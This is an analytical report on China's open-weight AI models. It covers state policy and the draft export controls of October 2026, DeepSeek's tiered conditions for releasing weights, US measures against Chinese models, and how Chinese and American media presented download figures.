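| "AI Plus" policy | August 2025 | Use of AI throughout the economy; credit for academics' open-source contributions |

The 2017 plan was about open-source development in general, which the government saw as a way to combine the strengths of Chinese organisations. The USCC says a second purpose was to reduce dependence on foreign proprietary software. The plan could not have been about open weights in today's sense because, as Webster points out, the Google paper that led to modern language models had appeared only a few days earlier.

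The two global documents serve China's diplomacy by presenting it as a country that shares AI, in implicit contrast to American export controls and closed models. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards. Singapore's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since AI Singapore has repeatedly changed base models and tests the resulting models by its own standards.

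Meinhardt and colleagues describe the language of domestic policies as diverse and often vague. They found that the state mainly created favourable conditions for open-weight developers and rarely subsidised them directly. ByteDance's closed models are further evidence that the state let companies decide whether to release their weights.

### State strategy or company choice

According to the brief, DeepSeek succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support". Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 had attracted wide attention, and the AI Plus policy came seven months after R1. Officials seem to have embraced a success they had not planned. Meinhardt and colleagues still credit the state with helping indirectly through years of educating engineers and funding AI research.

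The brief's finding applies to DeepSeek and not to every Chinese lab. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, for instance, and has state investors.

The USCC's *Two Loops* gives the state a larger role, describing openness as part of an industrial strategy with two cycles that strengthen each other. In the digital cycle, free models attract developers whose adaptations and discoveries improve later models. In the physical cycle, factories and robotics companies use small open models, and the data they produce helps train better ones. A factory might adapt Qwen to spot faulty parts, then use the new images to improve the next version. American chip controls do little to stop the physical cycle, because small models don't need the most advanced chips.

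The physical cycle is the more original idea, but when a factory runs Qwen on its own machines, its data improves only its own model. Alibaba and other developers can learn from that data only if the factory shares it. The same paper cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered" in 2025. The government is building platforms for sharing data, but it is too early to count this as an advantage China already has.

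The USCC paper also links state support to the number of open models. By its count, based on Epoch AI's data, China's total rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while America's rose from 213 to 622. Governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou invested millions in open-source AI. But ChatGPT set off a rush to build models in the same years, so the increase alone can't show what the money achieved. Much of the wider support, such as cheap electricity for data centres, would have helped closed developers equally.

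Luong's *Two Loops* is inconsistent about China's motive. The introduction does not settle whether China prefers openness or merely adapted to necessity, but the conclusion, as quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, calls openness "a coherent doctrine". The evidence fits the introduction better. Companies chose to publish weights for their own reasons, and the state had made that choice easier and later found it useful. State support could therefore weaken if officials came to see open models as a danger.

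### Signs of tighter control in 2026

In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no imminent policy change but warned that a major incident could bring one quickly. By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials and scholars were openly discussing limits.

At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control over open-source technology. Two months later, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. ChinaTechNews' summary of that report, *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), said the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that analysts thought regulation might change soon.

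In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was converging on "tiered governance". Under this approach, companies could publish ordinary models freely, but they would need a security review for frontier models and would keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Their evidence came mainly from legal scholars and from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. They acknowledged that the idea had not appeared in legislation.

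They also explained why Beijing had tolerated open weights for so long. Chinese ministries, banks and military users can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to models whose weights they have. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing a very large model adds little danger, because few people have the hardware to run it at scale and the United States already has stronger models.

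Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since the state already controls China's internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets would be more likely to do so.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science published a draft that partly confirmed Cheung and Wang's prediction. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. The public could comment until 15 November.

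China's draft export controls would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code and restrict the export of those that help find security flaws. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the proposal also targets the highest-ranked general models, so it could affect the flagship models of several companies in this report.

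The draft is lenient toward open models, however. It exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to release restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson said approval would follow almost as soon as the company applied. Foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an app or paid interface would not count as an export. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count, though a company using its own foreign cloud could also get an automatic licence.

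| | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Ministries' draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | Filing with a regulator | No export control |
| Frontier or restricted technology | Export controls and a security assessment | Export licence, automatic for open-source release |
| Most sensitive technology | In principle no open release | Export ban |

The two schemes differ most in the middle row. Chen wanted a real assessment before a company published a frontier model, whereas the draft promises quick approval. But even an automatic licence gives officials a step at which they could later refuse. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues this in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, although it isn't doing so now.

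One part of the notice took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CCTV-linked account as saying that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

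Open releases continued. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on Z.ai's release within a week of the export-control notice, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. No final list seems to have followed by early December. By then, Beijing had decided to watch such exports more closely but had not decided to stop open releases.

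Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that restrictions would begin around late 2028, perhaps with delayed foreign releases. The draft came much sooner, but it would not delay most open models, so their forecast could still prove right. Models users have already downloaded would keep working either way.

### DeepSeek's own limits

Companies may also decide to hold models back themselves. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 keeps open release as the company's aim but sets conditions for its most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels:

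1. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model available, DeepSeek can publish it.
2. If it equals or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must first carry out further analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release.
3. If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek assesses four dangers separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model could therefore be at the first level for biology and the third for cyberattacks. Before deciding whether to release a model openly, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters that protect its own app.

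The third level may not apply soon, at least for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models in the British and American tests of July 2026. If DeepSeek did reach that level, its policy would give it a safety reason to keep a model closed just as the model became valuable enough to sell, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest had mattered more.

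### American measures

The US government has encouraged American open models while restricting some Chinese ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called open-weight models a strategic asset and asked for stronger export controls against China. The next month, OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. Lambert's ATOM Project cited China's growing lead to argue for much more investment in American open models.

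In 2026 the US government focused on individual Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, but the listing does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and remains one of the leading open-weight developers.

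The Department of Homeland Security went further, ordering 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' software built on DeepSeek's technology. The order dates from late July but became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek.

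The order probably has little direct effect on adoption, because private users can still run DeepSeek (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*) and the order doesn't name Qwen, which has most of the downloads. The order could matter more to software suppliers. A company that sells to the Treasury would have to know whether any part of its product uses a DeepSeek model, including parts bought from others. Some suppliers may avoid all Chinese models to save themselves the trouble.

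China's commerce ministry called the order a discriminatory abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Four days earlier, the ministry had cited national security as a reason for its own export controls.

Broader American action had not followed by mid-October. Cheung and Wang report that by July, people in Washington were discussing labels showing a model's origin and a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. After K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no comprehensive new policy against distillation. Anthropic acted on its own, for example by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract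 Claude's reasoning. Zhou also counts efforts to strengthen American open models as part of the response.

### DeepSeek's part in the American shift

Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek's R1 and later Chinese models "likely played a pivotal role" in making Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights. They also concede that some of the policy changes were already under way.

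The order of events partly supports them. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and David Sacks, his adviser on AI, cited it as a reason for lighter regulation. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and it released gpt-oss in August. OpenAI is the strongest case for R1 having played a pivotal role, because it had kept its language models closed for years and changed course soon after a Chinese competitor succeeded with open ones.

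The case is weaker for government policy. Five days before R1 came out, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, so the US government had already decided not to control open models in this way. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. Sacks may also have already favoured light regulation and used R1 as a convenient argument for it.

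Not every American company became more open, either. Meta and Google had published models long before R1, and the USCC cites reports from late 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship closed. Calling R1 "pivotal" therefore seems fair for OpenAI's decision and for how American politicians talked about open models. But R1 mostly strengthened the government's existing position on federal rules for open weights.

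## Chinese state media coverage of the download lead

Chinese state media usually reported the download figures correctly but often described them too broadly. The main outlets are the news agency Xinhua, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily and its sister paper Global Times, the English-language China Daily, and CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel.

Chinese state media began covering the lead before the Stanford brief appeared. CGTN's *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* (2025), published on 27 November, reported download shares of 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States. CGTN called this "a significant advantage", which overstates a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The word "market" was easier to justify, since Longpre and colleagues also wrote of market share in the first version of their paper.

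### Qwen's 700 million downloads

On 13 January 2026 Xinhua reported that Qwen had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, making it "the most popular open-source AI system worldwide". The article, *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), credits that statement to the Qwen team. It also reports, citing Hugging Face data, that Qwen had passed Llama by October 2025 and that in December it had more downloads than its next eight rivals combined.

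The total of 700 million Qwen downloads in January is plausible, because Lambert and Brand's separate count reaches about 789 million by the start of February. The December comparison is weaker, because the eight rivals don't include Google, whose downloads might have changed the result.

The label is less precise than the numbers. Qwen is a family of nearly 400 open-weight models, not a single open-source system, so "most downloaded family of open-weight language models" would have been accurate. The Qwen team claimed more than 180,000 derivatives, though Hugging Face counted about 113,000 two months later, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. The team also claimed the fastest download growth among "the five major open-source model vendors", but Xinhua didn't name the five or give their growth rates.

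Lahiri (2026) had reported the 700 million figure a few days earlier, on 12 January, in *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm*, without giving a source. The article credited the December comparison to AIBase, a consultancy that used Hugging Face data, and called the December number an estimate. Xinhua didn't mention AIBase or say that the number was an estimate. It probably didn't invent the label, since the cryptocurrency site MEXC had used almost the same words the day before. MEXC made a much worse mistake in its headline, *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), by counting downloads as users, since one person or test server can account for hundreds of downloads.

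Other outlets then copied the Xinhua report. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, published it nearly word for word the same afternoon as *Alibaba's Qwen Leads Global Open-Source AI Community With 700 Million Downloads* (2026). Hangzhou's city government put it on its website, and a regional site of China Daily (2026) carried it on 20 January. The German broadcaster DW used the download figure four days later.

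| Outlet | Description of Qwen | Source given for the 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri, 12 January | Family with 700 million downloads | None for the total |
| MEXC, 12 January | "700 million users" (headline) | None for the total |
| Xinhua and Bernama, 13 January | Most popular open-source AI system | The Qwen team |
| DW, 24 January | Most downloaded open-weight model | Hugging Face data, reported by Xinhua |

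DW corrected the label but made the total look more independent of Alibaba than Xinhua's version had. It also added American warnings about security flaws and censorship in Chinese models. None of the outlets had done its own count, though a reader who saw the figure in all of them might have thought it had been confirmed several times.

### A share of downloads as national strength

On 19 January, People's Daily published *From open source to global solutions* by Wei (2026), the head of AI research at CAICT, the state institute that also rates models for safety. Wei wrote that Chinese open-source language models "account for 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year". The percentage is correct, but Wei misdescribed it. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of models of every type, on one platform, and only while the models were less than a year old. Wei also left out the American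 share, so readers couldn't tell how narrow China's lead was.

He took the figure as a sign of the "overall strength of China's AI industry". Most of his examples of Chinese AI abroad were products such as firefighting drones and factory inspection systems. He didn't connect any of them to an open-weight model, so the download share can't be evidence of their success.

In April, CGTN (2026) similarly applied Hugging Face's 41% to language models alone and left out the American share. That share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on a news aggregator, which makes China's lead 4.5 points. Both shares are close to the 40% and 37% in Longpre and colleagues' data when uploaders with no country are excluded, so Hugging Face probably excluded them too.

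Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026) had already quoted the industry minister, Li Lecheng, on 5 March, during the annual session of China's legislature, as saying that Chinese open models "rank first globally in downloads". This was true of downloads on Hugging Face, though Xinhua gave no number or source.

The same report described OpenRouter's API calls as "user visits", although a programming agent can make dozens of calls for one person. Xinhua added that Chinese models had begun to surpass American ones on OpenRouter in February, but China's unbroken lead there started only in late April.

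In December 2025, Global Times' Chinese site published a translated opinion article by Imran Khalid from the American website Eurasia Review. Khalid cited Stanford for the finding that Qwen and DeepSeek had more derivatives than any other base models since early 2025. The Stanford brief took that finding from CAISI, a US government body that would have been a more persuasive source for his argument. Khalid also wrote that Chinese open models supported nearly 30% of AI applications worldwide. This seems to generalize from OpenRouter, one small platform where those models accounted for nearly 30% of tokens in some weeks of 2025.

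The two Xinhua reports and Wei's article do not mention the brief's findings on jailbreaks and censorship, or its warning that adoption is hard to measure. A short news item about downloads has little need to discuss jailbreaks, but leaving out the measurement warning is more serious because the warning bears directly on a headline such as "leads global adoption".

### Public good and chip controls

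State media tend to explain the lead in the same terms. They say that China shares its technology while the United States restricts it, that poorer countries benefit, and that Chinese engineers succeed without the best chips.

Li called AI a global "public good" in March. In July, Xinhua wrote that Chinese open-weight models would help close an "intelligence gap" for less developed nations. China Daily quoted a foreign executive, Mathias Gabrysch of the telecommunications alliance GTI, who called models such as DeepSeek "a genuine contribution to the global public good". These claims have some merit, since the Kenyan insurer got a useful model for free. But the national download shares are based on the developer's country, not the user's, so they don't measure how much of the benefit reaches poorer countries.

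Shao (2025) took up the theme of chip controls in a CGTN commentary of 27 December 2025, praising Chinese companies for "turning constraints into opportunities". One of the examples was TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which has little to do with American chip controls. Download counts are also poor evidence of how far the controls have held back China's best models, because most Qwen downloads are of small models, which take much less computing power to train than a flagship.

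### Race and threat in American coverage

American writers used some of the same figures to describe a contest. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), a newsletter article that cites the 700 million downloads, begins by calling China's open-source AI a "looming threat". IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026), a post on an engineering society's blog, refers to "the real competitive threat from DeepSeek and its peers". The threat is commercial, since free Chinese models could take customers from American companies that charge for access.

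Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told DW that China was positioning itself "rhetorically as a multilateral, open, and development-focused global leader", and that this message had more appeal abroad as Washington talked of dominance. Chinese media can also sound competitive. Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese news in English, described a Xinhua article from around March in which China was "racing to secure strategic advantages".

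Both kinds of coverage treat downloads as a measure of national strength, which Longpre and colleagues later warned against. The Deep View also reported a WIRED analysis that fits neither story well. Among more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Llama was a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions, while Qwen played a part in more than 60 by American authors. Researchers in each country were relying on the other's models, though the counts also depend on how many papers each country submitted.

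### August to November 2026

By August, state media were writing less about downloads and more about use. On 11 August, Global Times reported OpenRouter's weekly token totals for Chinese and American models and described the American total as "about three times less". The Chinese total was 3.7 times the American one, so the newspaper understated China's lead.

Global Times was less careful in describing openness. It noted that MiniMax's H3 was first on Hugging Face's trending list, and quoted an analyst who named MiniMax among the companies whose open-weight models developers can download, customise and build on. It didn't mention the regional restrictions in H3's licence, which apply to American and European users, among others. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, concluded that "technological blockades cannot hold back innovation".

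Coverage of Qwen's claimed 3 billion downloads later that week shows that state ownership was a poor guide to accuracy. Alibaba gave Bloomberg the number in an emailed statement. Bloomberg's article in Fortune said the downloads had accumulated "in the past six months" and called Qwen the world's "No. 1 artificial-intelligence model". A day later, Zhang repeated the six-month claim in Global Times and attributed the 3 billion downloads to Hugging Face. The day after that, the China Daily article reprinted by CCPIT correctly separated Alibaba's total for all platforms from Hugging Face's own count. The American trade site eWeek made the same distinction in *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*, although it too wrote of a "race".

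In October, Global Times turned from company statements to foreign research. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reported Choi's finding that 49.3% of new South Korean derivatives had a Chinese base model. Like some Korean newspapers, she left out the word "derivatives" and wrote about models in general. But she also reported that the price advantage of Chinese models narrowed considerably over a full set of tests.

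Ma did not mention that none of the 102 smaller Korean companies surveyed reported using Chinese AI services. Global Times' Chinese-language article on the same study did, so the newspaper told its readers in China more about the study than it told its readers abroad.

People's Daily published a long article on open models in Chinese on 21 November and in English on 27 November. The English version explains that "open source" in AI mainly means "open weights". This is an improvement on January's coverage and on President Xi's July call for "open source, collaboration and sharing", which Scientific American had criticised for blurring that distinction. The article also gives more space to business models and factory use, such as a system at the screen maker BOE that finds and repairs defects.

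The article is less reliable on Singapore. It says Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 "was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens", but that figure is for Alibaba's training of the base model, Qwen3. It also says local users received the model well, which is hard to reconcile with a few thousand downloads a month.

The Chinese version, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), has passages on Chinese chips that the English one lacks. In them, the food-delivery company Meituan describes training a trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic hardware, and a chipmaker's chairman discusses designing products for open models. The editors therefore told the story of success without American chips mainly to readers in China. They also put the total of more than 10 billion downloads in the Chinese headline.

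### The 10 billion downloads

The total of 10 billion downloads comes from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, though CGTN had already used it on 28 April without naming a source. The ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, gave it at a press conference on 20 July. In Chen's (2026) long report of his remarks for the Beijing News, *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*, the figure takes up one clause in a review of industrial output, exports and company profits. Wang didn't say which platforms or models were counted, when the count began or how it treated repeat downloads.

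The clause in Chen's Chinese text doesn't specify Chinese models either, though the context implies it. State media specified that the models were Chinese when they translated the figure into Korean the same day (CRI's *中 인공지능 오픈소스 대형모델, 전 세계서 100억 회 이상 다운로드* (2026)) and into English and Japanese the next day. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) kept the broad term "AI models". People's Daily Online's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026) narrowed the term to language models, although the Chinese term for "large models" can also cover image and video generators.

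Attribution became vaguer as the number spread. In August, Chen and He introduced it in China Electronics News with only "it is understood". *我国人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, repeated it in a report on another government press conference two weeks later. In October, Ma placed the "cumulative" total "in the first half of 2026", which could mislead readers into thinking all 10 billion downloads happened in six months.

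The figure was still "more than 10 billion" in late November, seven months after CGTN used it. By Hugging Face's count, Qwen alone was gaining about 290 million downloads a month in 2026, or roughly 2 billion in seven months. "More than 10 billion" remains true as the total grows, but the figure doesn't appear to have been updated.

The ministry does not appear to have published its method for calculating the figure, and the known counts are much lower. Alibaba claimed just over 3 billion downloads for Qwen across all platforms by August. If Qwen accounted for 82% of Chinese downloads, as it did in Lambert and Brand's count, all Chinese developers together would have had about 3.7 billion. A much broader count might reach 10 billion by including image generators, search models, copies on other people's accounts and every automatic request on Chinese platforms. Since the ministry hasn't explained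 which of these it included, nobody can check its total or compare it with an American one.
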